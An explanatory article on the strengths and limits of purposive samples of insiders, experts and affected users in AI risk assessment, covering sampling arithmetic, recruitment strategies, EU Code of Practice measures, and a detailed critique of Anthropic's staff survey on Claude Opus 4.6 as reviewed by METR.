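# Safety judgements about AI from insiders, experts and affected users who were not randomly sampled

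## Why ask people who were not chosen at random?

Developers, regulators and researchers often judge how dangerous an AI system is by asking people who know something about it. These may be the developer's own staff, specialists in a field where the system could do harm, or users it has already harmed. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had roughly reached the scores on automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could do the job. One of the 16 never answered the question directly, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the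 Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment by an organisation that tests frontier models.

Sixteen employees of one company are not a representative sample of the people who use Claude. Whether that is a flaw depends on what their judgements are meant to show.

### Random and purposive samples

In statistics, the population is everyone a conclusion should cover, such as all of a company's researchers or all weekly users of a chatbot. Survey researchers can rarely question everyone, so they question a sample. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "random". Stopping whoever walks past a railway station does not produce a random sample, because people who never go there have no chance of selection and nobody knows the chances of the rest.

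Known chances allow a researcher to calculate a margin of error. To estimate the share $p$ of people who would answer yes to a question, to within $e$ either way at 95 per cent confidence, the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

members. In the worst case, $p = 0.5$, a margin of five points gives 384.2, so 385 people. Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, an article by the sociologist Mario Small on choosing cases for fieldwork, gives this figure for a population of two million. For a population of only 1,000 he gives 278. The size of the sample matters far more than the size of the population, and sixteen people drawn at random would leave a margin of about 25 points.

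A sample is representative if studying it gives results similar to those from studying the whole population. People can easily confuse this with being typical. Small imagines a researcher who finds a woman with the characteristics of the average American (36 years old, married, a high school education, earnings of $36,911) and interviews her about Turkey's admission to the European Union. The researcher could not infer the average American's opinion from hers, even after 200 more hours of interviewing.

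In a purposive sample, the researcher picks people for what they know or have lived through. Michael Quinn Patton, whose textbook on qualitative evaluation did much to make the practice respectable, called such people and settings "information-rich" cases. In a self-selected sample, people decide for themselves whether to take part, often for reasons linked to their answers. A web form that invites reports of harm from chatbots will mostly attract people with harm to report. Self-selection also affects the other kinds of sample, because people can decline a researcher's invitation.

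Anthropic wanted to learn about the model, and used its staff roughly as a way to measure it. A random sample of employees would instead have given a good estimate of the share of employees who believe the model could replace a junior researcher. It would have included people in finance and legal who had perhaps never watched the model attempt a week-long research task. Random sampling is the right method for studying a population's own experiences or opinions, such as how many users something has happened to or how many approve of it. When the subject is a machine or a mechanism, it is usually better to ask the people who have been best placed to observe it.

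### Who has the best view

Insiders, experts and affected users come up often in this field, and "informant" here means a member of any of these three groups.

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer with non-public knowledge of its systems or practices. Insiders can work with a model before its release, and some see versions that the public never gets. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested "helpful-only" snapshots, which are copies of the model without its safeguards. Insiders also know how the company reached a decision and what it left out of the announcement. They know less about the world outside the company. Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of the threat actors and the relevant capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

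Domain experts know a field in which an AI system could do harm, such as medicine, biology or security, so they can tell whether an answer that looks right would work. In one of Anthropic's trials, Opus 4.6 made critical errors that led to non-viable laboratory protocols, and a lay reader would probably not have noticed them. Experts can also compare remedies. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures that developers could take against large-scale risks. Between 70 and 91 per cent of them, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. However, experts often lack experience of the particular model, especially before its release.

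Affected users are people who have been harmed by using an AI system, or who are especially exposed to such harm. They know what happened after the conversation ended, such as whether they stopped taking a medicine, what they hid from their family, or how a habit grew over some weeks. The developer's logs contain the conversation at most. But affected users are in a poor position to know why the system answered as it did, and some cannot tell whether it caused the harm or they just happened to be using it at the time.

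### Why a random sample is often out of reach

Researchers who want a random sample often cannot get one. For example, only the developer and its invited testers have used an unreleased model, so a random sample of the public would include almost no one with anything to report about it.

To give every member of a population a known chance of selection, a researcher needs a list to draw from, such as a register or a customer database. Nobody keeps a register of people whom chatbots have harmed, and some of those people do not know that a chatbot harmed them. A researcher could instead sample all users and look for the harmed ones, but would need a large sample if serious harm is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand has come to serious harm. A random sample of 385 users would contain none of them with probability $0.999^{385}$, about 68 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure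 of including even one, the researcher would need about 3,000 users, and would quite likely still have only a handful of people to interview.

Specialists are scarce, and random selection works badly when a study includes only a few people. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) argue that random sampling is typically not viable for political science case studies when the number of cases to select is small, so the researcher has to choose them deliberately. If a field has 50 specialists and only five have hands-on experience of the technique that matters, a randomly chosen panel of five will include none of them 58 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the field could invite those five directly.

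A random sample can also become biased when people refuse to take part. Small invents a student, Jane, who wants to interview working-class African Americans about immigration and telephones 100 people picked at random from a directory. Sixty hang up, 40 agree to talk, and 35 go through with it, which Small considers highly optimistic. Those 35 were polite enough to listen, friendly enough to make an appointment and outgoing enough to confide in a stranger for two hours. Jane knows nothing about the other 65, so she cannot adjust for the difference. Small compares her with a researcher who finds people through personal referrals and interviews 75 out of 100. By the standards of classical statistics both samples have a bias problem, even though Jane chose her 100 people at random. Refusals may well be a worse problem in AI safety, since an employee under a confidentiality agreement or a family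 in the middle of a lawsuit has a reason for silence that is connected with what they would say.

### A hazard exists, it is this common, it is acceptable

Random sampling is often impossible, but that alone does not make a purposive sample good evidence. How much a purposive sample can support depends on which of three kinds of claim it is used for.

The claim that a hazard exists is the easiest to support. Small argues that a single well-executed case study is enough for a researcher to say that a process, practice or mechanism exists. If one pharmacist has an authentic transcript of a chatbot recommending a lethal dose, then the chatbot can do that, no matter how researchers found the pharmacist.

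The opposite claim, that a hazard does not exist or that a model cannot do something, is much harder to support because it covers every attempt that anyone might make with any tools. Anthropic's staff survey had to support a claim of this kind. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it relied substantially on other evidence and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and wording.

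Claims about how a hazard arises fall somewhere in between. Informants can describe the chain of events in detail, but cases that all ended badly don't show how often the same events end harmlessly. Small quotes a 2002 complaint by the sociologist Alejandro Portes and colleagues that case studies of migrants who keep close ties to their home countries describe those migrants in detail but contain little about migrants who don't. Studies of harmed users have the same problem. If nine in ten harmed users talked to a chatbot late at night, late-night use might be dangerous, or most heavy users might just be awake then. To find out which, a researcher has to look at people who used the chatbot in the same way and came to no harm.

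A purposive sample cannot establish prevalence, the share of a population in which something occurs, because the researcher's own choices determine the proportions. If a researcher recruits 40 people through a support group for harmed users and 30 of them report the same kind of harm, the 75 per cent describes the support group and the recruiting. Small insists that even after a well-conducted interview study, the researcher should not report that some percentage of the population holds a view. Likewise, the percentages from the 76 experts describe those 76, and extending them to experts in general requires a further argument about who accepted the invitation. An expert can still estimate prevalence, as when a doctor who has followed years of poisoning records says how often a certain error occurs. The quality of that estimate depends on the records and on her calibration (the match between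 her stated confidence and how often she is right), and has little to do with how a researcher found her.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts. Someone has to decide what the benefits are worth and who may fairly bear the burdens, and virologists have no special authority on those questions. A random sample can measure how many people would accept the risk, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Purposive sampling can reveal considerations that belong in the decision. For example, an affected user may point out a burden that nobody at the company had thought to count, and that burden deserves weight however few people raised it.

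### From the people asked to the people not asked

A purposive sample gives no margin of error, but most qualitative researchers think its findings can still apply beyond the people in it. Their alternative to statistical generalisation is usually called transferability, meaning a reasoned case that a finding about some people or settings also holds for others that resemble them. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba established the term in qualitative research in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They argued that the original researcher should give readers a description full enough to compare settings, and that the person who wants to apply the finding elsewhere has to make the comparison.

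Small reaches a similar conclusion using the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell's distinction between statistical and logical inference. In his example, another invented student, Bill, studies one poor neighbourhood. Suppose Bill sees a lot of public cocaine use there and concludes that the average poor neighbourhood has a lot of it too. Only the laws of probability could justify that conclusion, and they can't do so from one neighbourhood. Suppose Bill also notices that after a crime some residents retreat into their homes while others organise, and that the organisers' families have lived there for a generation and helped to found the community centre. He proposes that people's reaction to crime depends on their attachment to the place. This may be wrong and needs testing, but there is a reason to expect it elsewhere, and it gives other researchers something specific to look for. Small adds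 that labelling a study "hypothesis-generating" does not help, because the label applies equally to Bill's good hypothesis and his bad one.

Interviews with people who came to harm during long conversations with a chatbot could also lead to either kind of claim. Concluding that most heavy users come to harm would repeat Bill's mistake about cocaine. A better hypothesis would be that when a distressed user talks for hours, whether the chatbot's safeguards hold depends on how far the conversation has drifted from its opening. Researchers can test that on other users and models.

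Laboratory psychologists already learn from people who were not chosen at random. Small describes an imaginary experimenter who finds that black students at one university do worse on a test when they are told beforehand that it measures IQ. He suspects that the fear of confirming a stereotype is responsible, so he repeats the experiment at another university, and then with women and men, since there is also a stereotype about gender and mathematics. After many such trials, none of them with a random sample, he has good reason to believe in the mechanism, though he can't say what percentage of people it affects.

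With transferability, however, no formula gives the probability that the argument from resemblance is wrong, and honest people can disagree about which resemblances count. AI adds a difficulty that Bill does not face, because the system must also resemble the one that informants described, and developers replace their models within months. An account of harm from one version applies to its successor only if the cause of the harm remains.

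### Where these judgements enter formal risk assessment

Anthropic used the sixteen answers as one input among several. Internal teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and the company consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then made the decision. Anthropic expects to rely more on judgement as models become too capable for the available tests, and wrote that evaluations of long, complex work may need to depend more on experts.

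European guidance also provides for such evidence. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which also describes these alternatives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

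That chapter names the kinds of informants described above. Under Measure 3.1, developers gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm, and the measure lists eight example methods. Most involve documents and data, including literature reviews and incident databases. The last two are expert interviews or panels, and participatory research such as lay interviews, surveys and community consultations, for instance into a model's effects on people in vulnerable groups. The list is introduced with "such as", so a developer can satisfy the measure without using either of these two. For the period after release, Measure 3.5 adds user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogue with affected stakeholders, again as examples.

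What developers learn this way feeds into several later steps:

- They use it to compile the list of risks that the model might pose (Measure 2.1) and to design tests of the model (Measure 3.2).
- They take it into account when they estimate the probability and severity of harm, as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution (Measure 3.4).
- They take it into account again when they decide whether the risk is acceptable, against criteria that they have set and justified beforehand and with a safety margin for error (Measure 4.1).

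These steps correspond fairly closely to the three kinds of claim. Staff are covered separately in Measure 8.3, on risk culture, where one sign of health is that employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These surveys measure whether staff feel able to speak, not how dangerous they think the model is. Measure 3.1 has no rule on how a developer should choose the people it consults, or what it should record about those who declined. A developer could therefore use the same expert panel to add a hazard to the list, where a few well-placed people are enough, and to estimate its probability, where the choice of panel and the experts' calibration matter a great deal.

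## How are informants chosen, and how many are enough?

Patton's textbook on qualitative research lists about 15 purposive strategies for choosing informants. Studies of AI mostly use some mixture of six. Each strategy relies on a guess about who has the relevant knowledge, so it misses knowledgeable people when that guess is wrong.

### Six ways of picking people

In criterion sampling, the researcher sets conditions and invites only people who meet them. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of how AI professionals see bias, required at least three years of direct experience in developing, governing or ethically overseeing AI systems, and approached candidates through LinkedIn messages. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, accepted either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research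 contributions. Rules like these exclude people with no relevant background, but they also exclude a contractor who has spent eighteen months reading a chatbot's worst conversations. They could also admit someone who has worked in AI governance for three years but has never examined a biased system.

Maximum variation sampling selects people who differ as much as possible on characteristics that might matter. If they all describe the same problem, it is probably not a quirk of one workplace. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025), a study of how AI could help scholars analyse interviews, sought participants from different research fields and methodological traditions. However, all 15 came from the researchers' own professional networks, and 12 were early in their careers. Researchers can only vary the characteristics they think of. A small sample also can't cover many combinations of them,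 since four yes-or-no characteristics already make 16.

Extreme case sampling selects cases with unusual outcomes. *African Primary Care Research*, a guide to interviewing, gives outstanding successes and notable failures as examples. In a chatbot study, a researcher might interview the families of people who went to hospital after weeks of long conversations with the chatbot. Such cases show the whole course of events, including late steps that milder cases never reach, but they leave out milder harms, which may affect far more people. Patton's list also includes intensity sampling, which *The use of purposeful sampling in a qualitative evidence synthesis* describes as choosing cases that show the phenomenon strongly but not extremely. Heavy users who noticed a bad habit and cut back would fit this description.

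In reputational sampling, the researcher invites people whom others in the field regard as knowledgeable. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how AI projects recruit the people their systems affect. They contacted ten researchers who they knew had done such projects, interviewed five, and acknowledged that their own networks, interests and reputations had biased the selection. A reputation usually comes from publishing and speaking in public, but many of the people who know most about an unreleased model may do neither because their employers forbid it.

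Snowball sampling recruits new informants through existing ones. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They found the first few on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to help recruit others. This method suits an occupation that has no register, and a colleague's introduction can reassure someone who would ignore a stranger. However, it misses people whom nobody names, such as an employee who has fallen out with the team. The wording of the request also affects who is recruited. *African Primary Care Research* recommends asking particularly for people known to have strong views, which helps find critics but is less useful for learning what their quieter colleagues have noticed.

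Quota sampling fixes the number of people from each group in advance. Nielsen (2000), a usability specialist, recommends three or four people from each group if there are two groups, and three from each if there are more. For an AI tutor, that could mean three pupils, three teachers and three parents. A quota guarantees that teachers are included, but the interviewer will tend to fill it with whoever is easiest to reach, perhaps three friends from one school. Quota sampling also leaves out any group that isn't on the list.

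### One invitation list, followed to the end

Most studies describe their recruitment in a sentence or two. Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling and demographics appendix*, give enough detail to show where a panel came from. To recruit experts on disinformation, they used reputational sampling, building a list of 304 people found through conference and institutional mailing lists, professional networks and relevant publications. They then added snowball sampling by asking everyone on the list to forward the invitation to other experts. According to the main article, *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence* (2024), people could forward it within their professional networks but not post it on social media.

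Sixty-six experts enrolled. Of these, 48 joined an online forum, 34 wrote at least one comment there, and 42 completed the final survey. The 22 per cent obtained by dividing 66 by 304 is not a response rate, because some of the 66 may have come through forwarded invitations and nobody knows how many people received one.

The demographic questions were optional, and 42 people gave a country. Fifteen were in Australia, seven in the United Kingdom and five in the United States. The researchers got ethics approval from the University of Melbourne, so the Australian share probably reflects their own contacts. None of the 42 came from Africa or Latin America. The panel ranked the neglect of disinformation in languages other than English among the five most important barriers for the next five years, but with 29 of the 42 in mainly English-speaking countries, it was badly placed to describe that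 problem.

Kruger and colleagues write that their sample "can be considered representative" because they recruited across fields, sectors and regions. Recruiting this way can make a sample varied, but it doesn't make it statistically representative, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that the sample favours people in established professional networks. They also say there that most of the sample was in Australia, but their appendix counts only 15 of the 42 respondents there. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the researchers published the numbers.

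### When to stop asking

Interview researchers usually stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews bring nothing new. *Beyond the Algorithm* recruited until it reached saturation. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reached it at about the twelfth interview, and the team held three more to confirm it.

Saturation applies only to the kind of people interviewed. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who ask AI for relationship advice, stopped at saturation after 26 interviews with users aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese. Further interviews with similar users might well have added little, but that is no reason to expect the same of interviews with, say, 60-year-olds in Brazil.

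The rule can also stop a study too early. SAP's *5 users are enough* (2014), a post on the software company's blog, counted the new problems that each participant in a usability test revealed. The rate of new observations dropped at around the seventh to tenth participant, but a team that stopped there would have missed roughly 35 issues. SAP's fitted curve suggested that it would take 78 participants before each extra one revealed less than one new issue.

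Clarke and Braun, psychologists known for their work on thematic analysis (a method of finding patterns in interviews), make a more basic objection in *To saturate or not to saturate?*. They argue that researchers generate meaning by interpreting what people tell them, so there is no fixed stock of themes for an interviewer to use up. The objection is strong for a study of what trust in a chatbot means to its users. It is weaker for a list of hazards, because whether a chatbot has recommended a lethal dose to somebody doesn't depend as much on interpretation. But researchers still have to decide whether two complaints describe one problem or two, and those who lump complaints together will reach saturation sooner.

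Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, say that researchers apply the term "saturation" inconsistently, and propose "information power" instead. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people it needs. They say this depends on five things: the aim of the study, how specific the sample is to that aim, the use of established theory, the quality of the dialogue, and the strategy of analysis. A study with a narrow question needs few participants if they know that particular subject and the interviews are good. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees does well on aim and specificity, since it asked about one model and its respondents had worked with it. It does worse on dialogue, because an interviewer could have pressed the employee who gave no direct answer.

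Information power requires researchers to explain why their sample is large enough, and they can use it to plan the sample before interviews begin. However, it sets no threshold, and researchers rate their own study on five scales without units, so an optimistic team can justify almost any number of informants. It also doesn't estimate the probability that no informant has mentioned a particular hazard.

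### The chance that somebody has met the problem

For that there is a simple formula. Let $p$ be the chance that one informant has met a problem. The chance that this informant has not met it is $1-p$. If the informants are independent of each other, the chance that none of $n$ has met it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one has is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one person in ten has met a problem, the chance that at least one of 18 informants has met it is 85 per cent, because $0.9^{18}$ is about 0.15. If only one in a hundred has met it, the chance is 17 per cent.

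| Share of people who have met the problem | 7 informants | 18 informants | 50 informants | Informants needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 92% | 99.8% | almost 100% | 7 |
| 10% | 52% | 85% | 99.5% | 22 |
| 5% | 30% | 60% | 92% | 45 |
| 1% | 7% | 17% | 39% | 230 |

Product testers have used this reasoning since the early 1990s. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that a closely related model fitted the results of 11 studies well. Nielsen later took 31 per cent as a typical value of $p$, which gives 84 per cent for five people. The advice that five test users are enough comes from this calculation. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* argues that the typical value is optimistic and that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how people differ in the problems they discover.

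Using an average value of $p$ can overstate how many problems a sample will reveal. Suppose half of a system's problems each affect 60 per cent of users and the other half each affect 2 per cent. With the average of 31 per cent, the formula predicts that five users will reveal 84 per cent of the problems. But they will actually reveal about 99 per cent of the common problems and only 10 per cent of the rare ones, or about 54 per cent overall. The rare problems may well be the ones that matter for safety, so it is better to choose $p$ for the hazard in question than to use an average.

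The value of $p$ must also account for whether an informant noticed the problem and is willing to describe it, and whether the researcher recognises the description. *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), a simulation study of sample sizes, lists willingness and the researcher's ability among the factors that affect this probability. If one employee in ten has seen a hazard but a confidentiality agreement stops half of those employees from describing it, $p$ falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and the chance of hearing about it from at least one of 18 people falls from 85 to 60 per cent.

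### Why choosing well beats choosing at random

The table also shows that choosing informants well can reduce the number needed. Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose for a child's medicine. One user in a hundred has seen the error, but three in ten children's pharmacists have, because worried parents bring them the answers. Seven pharmacists would then have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one who had seen the error. It would take about 230 randomly drawn users to reach 90 per cent.

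Van Rijnsoever simulated 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 sources of information, and counted how many sources a researcher must consult before every piece of information has turned up at least once. When there were 101 pieces and the average chance of finding a piece in a given source was below 0.1, random selection generally took more than 1,000 sources. When the researcher consulted only sources that added something new, about 46 were enough. A researcher who knew in advance which source held the most new information needed about 20, though few researchers know that much.

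Efficient selection means that fewer people confirm each finding. In the simulations with rare information, random selection produced over 400 observations of each piece, while the best-informed selection produced one to three. A single account may be mistaken or self-serving, so a hazard reported by only one informant needs other support, such as a transcript or a test that reproduces it.

The researcher may also have chosen a group that doesn't know about the problem. Suppose there is a one in four chance that no pharmacist has ever seen the dosing error, perhaps because parents take their worries elsewhere. Fourteen pharmacists then have about a 74 per cent chance of revealing it, and adding more can't raise that above 75 per cent. If school nurses are just as likely to know about the error, independently of whether pharmacists do, seven pharmacists and seven nurses have a 90 per cent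 chance of revealing it. This is a good reason to combine criterion sampling with some variation, even when one group looks clearly best.

### What silence permits

Sometimes all 18 informants say that they have never met the problem. The formula also works backwards here. To find the largest share of the population that would still leave 18 people silent 5 per cent of the time, solve

$$(1-p)^{18}=0.05,$$

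which gives $p = 1-0.05^{1/18}$, about 0.153. So with 95 per cent confidence, no more than about 15 per cent of the population has met the problem. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of people, here 17 per cent.

A hazard that none of 18 informants reports may still be common. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of people who have met it is about 15 per cent, which is 15 million people for a chatbot with 100 million users. This bound holds only if the 18 were drawn at random from the population in question and would have reported the problem. If half of those affected would keep quiet, the bound rises to about 31 per cent. If the 18 came through referrals or answered an advertisement, the calculation gives no bound on the population.

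Silence from well-chosen informants can still be evidence that a hazard is absent, but its strength depends on how likely each of them would be to notice the hazard if it existed. If that chance is one half, seven independent experts would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time, so their silence is strong evidence. If the chance is one in twenty, they would all miss it about 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have to estimate this chance using their own judgement, so a report that relies on expert silence should state the estimate and defend it.

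The same arithmetic applies to saturation. The three confirming interviews in *From Assistance to Autonomy* produced nothing new, but with 95 per cent confidence this shows only that the chance of the next interview producing something new is at most 63 per cent. Even if half of all further interviews would produce something new, three in a row would produce nothing new one time in eight.

### Eighteen people who know the same things

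Every figure so far assumes that the informants are independent, but people who share an employer, a team or a circle of friends usually aren't. They use the same tools for similar tasks and have heard about the same incidents. In the worst case, the 18 informants come from three teams of six, and within each team either everybody has met the problem or nobody has, so the researcher has only three independent informants. If one team in ten has met the problem, the chance of hearing about it is then 27 per cent instead of 85, and if none of the 18 reports it, the upper bound on its prevalence is 63 per cent. Adding one person from a fourth team raises the chance of hearing about the problem to 34 per cent, but adding another person from the same three teams doesn't change it. Real teammates' experiences overlap less than this, so 18 colleagues will usually count for more than three independent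 informants but fewer than 18.

A blind spot that everyone shares is worse, because then $p$ is zero for the whole panel. If every informant uses a chatbot only in English, recruiting more like them will not reveal that its safeguards fail in Swahili.

Networks also make agreement look stronger than it is. Three colleagues who describe the same failure may all have heard about it from one person, so the researcher should ask each of them whether they saw it themselves.

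Reputational and snowball sampling are especially prone to this problem because they follow personal connections. All five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on such connections to find partners. One, who worked at a non-profit, often called strangers instead, because by staying close to home "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Approaching strangers takes more work and often fails; another interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration. An easier remedy is to start from several unconnected places. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, targeted 154 professionals at American companies and universities, and also approached support groups for under-represented people in computing, non-profits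 for disabled and queer people in technology, and employee groups inside companies.

### What a report should state about selection

*Series*, a set of practical guides to qualitative research, describes a sampling plan as a sampling method, a sample size and a procedure for recruiting people. Published work often gives less detail than this. Kim and colleagues collected 37 AI projects that involved affected people and other stakeholders, and several had too little documentation to classify who did the recruiting or how.

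To judge a panel, a reader needs to know which population the conclusion covers and why the researchers expected these people to know about it. The study should also report the starting points for recruitment, the wording of the invitation, and the number of people at each stage, from the invitation list to the last questionnaire. It should say so if nobody can count the people who saw an invitation. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys, but they also recruited through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which they have no such figures. They warn that people who nominate themselves may be more worried about AI than other experts.

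The report should also explain whom the researchers left out on purpose, and whether an employer, a lawyer or a contract limited what anyone could say. It should state the stopping rule and whether the researchers set it before or after seeing the answers. Van Rijnsoever suggests reporting how many times each piece of information came up. For hazards, it helps to add how many of those accounts were first-hand and how many separate teams or networks they came from. Details about teams could identify an insider who spoke in confidence, but the researchers can usually give the number of teams without naming any.

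## What can surveys of a developer's own staff show?

Anthropic surveyed sixteen employees about Claude Opus 4.6. They were well placed to judge it, but their answers also depended on the wording of the question, the options on the form, and how the company handled unexpected replies. Outsiders can check most of this because Anthropic published the results and METR read the questionnaire.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

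Anthropic's safety policy at the time set the threshold at a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the company would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue their own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. In one test, it made low-level code run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster.

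Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a staff survey that asked whether the model, with better scaffolding and tools, had a more than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Five of the 16 panel members had therefore given an answer that pointed towards the threshold, and Anthropic contacted all of them. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic wrote that in every case the person had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had a less favourable view of the model on reflection. It reported the result as 0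 of 16.

Anthropic's previous surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, and this time it added people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of the model can't have an informed opinion of it. It set no pass mark beforehand, but expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from most parts of the company.

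The respondents' reasons are more useful than the count. They wrote that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover, struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived, and lost track of large codebases. Some also reported that, with some guidance, it had finished tasks in less than a day that would take a junior researcher a week. These reports of success make it hard to rule out that someone could adapt the model to replace a junior researcher within three months.

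Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty. It said the case that the model had not crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model, and expected that near-future models could cross it. Less depended on the survey because Anthropic also chose to prepare a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. But in its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic used the same survey to support the stronger claim that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low.

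### METR's objections

METR reviewed that claim between March and May 2026. It saw the questionnaire, an internal review of the report and summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR hopes to remove that right from future reviews. METR graded each problem it found. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty to a claim, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the conclusion.

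| METR's objection to the survey | Grade | METR's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant | Add an option such as "<1% chance", or let people give any percentage |
| Staff are probably badly calibrated about AI's effect on their work | Significant | Nothing specific to this point |
| The title and wording may have encouraged a "no" | Minor | Use neutral wording |
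| Anthropic followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Nothing specific to this point |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Ask more people, and describe what access each had to the model and for how long |

The biggest problem is the lowest answer option, which covers everything from 0 to 50 per cent. An employee who puts the chance at 45 per cent has to tick the same box as one who puts it at one in a thousand. If all 16 had thought the chance was 30 per cent, which is not very low, the result would still have been 0 of 16. A larger sample would not fix this, since 1,600 employees ticking that box would leave the same range.

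The effect of the survey's framing is harder to judge. Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the company's next level of safeguards, and the introduction said that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table of a junior researcher's capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to Anthropic explaining the survey's purpose, but thought the title and wording could plausibly have made staff understate what the model could do. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but Anthropic could do so in a larger survey by giving half of the staff a neutral version.

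METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a direct follow-up message than on a form. It had no reason to think that this happened, though it had read only summaries. But even polite, neutral messages can bias the count if they go only to people who gave one answer. Suppose that four of the 16 really believe the model could replace a junior researcher, and that a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and tick the wrong box. Three of the four believers tick "likely", and so do three of the twelve doubters. All six receive a message, and the three doubters correct themselves. The company then reports three believers, because nobody asked the fourth, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. The follow-up has made the count more accurate, but the remaining error can only make the model look less capable. Anthropic could have checked for mistakes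 in the other direction by sending the same message to some of the eleven.

The published zero was also inaccurate, because it counted the employee who never answered directly as a "no". METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the summary of its original review, although Anthropic thought the person "was clearly answering something different". METR dropped this complaint from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

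METR also doubted that a perfect survey would have been enough. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction of research, AI progress could speed up enormously before any model had fully replaced a researcher. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation is enough to consider the risk low. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology.

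METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's published evidence alone. However, evidence from public use isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

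### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought the model had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after clarifying conversations with the respondents, as they had the last time, but this time it held none.

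Publishing the unrevised answers was an improvement because it lets readers see the disagreement. Anthropic's reason for discounting those answers is weaker, since it had questioned only one side last time.

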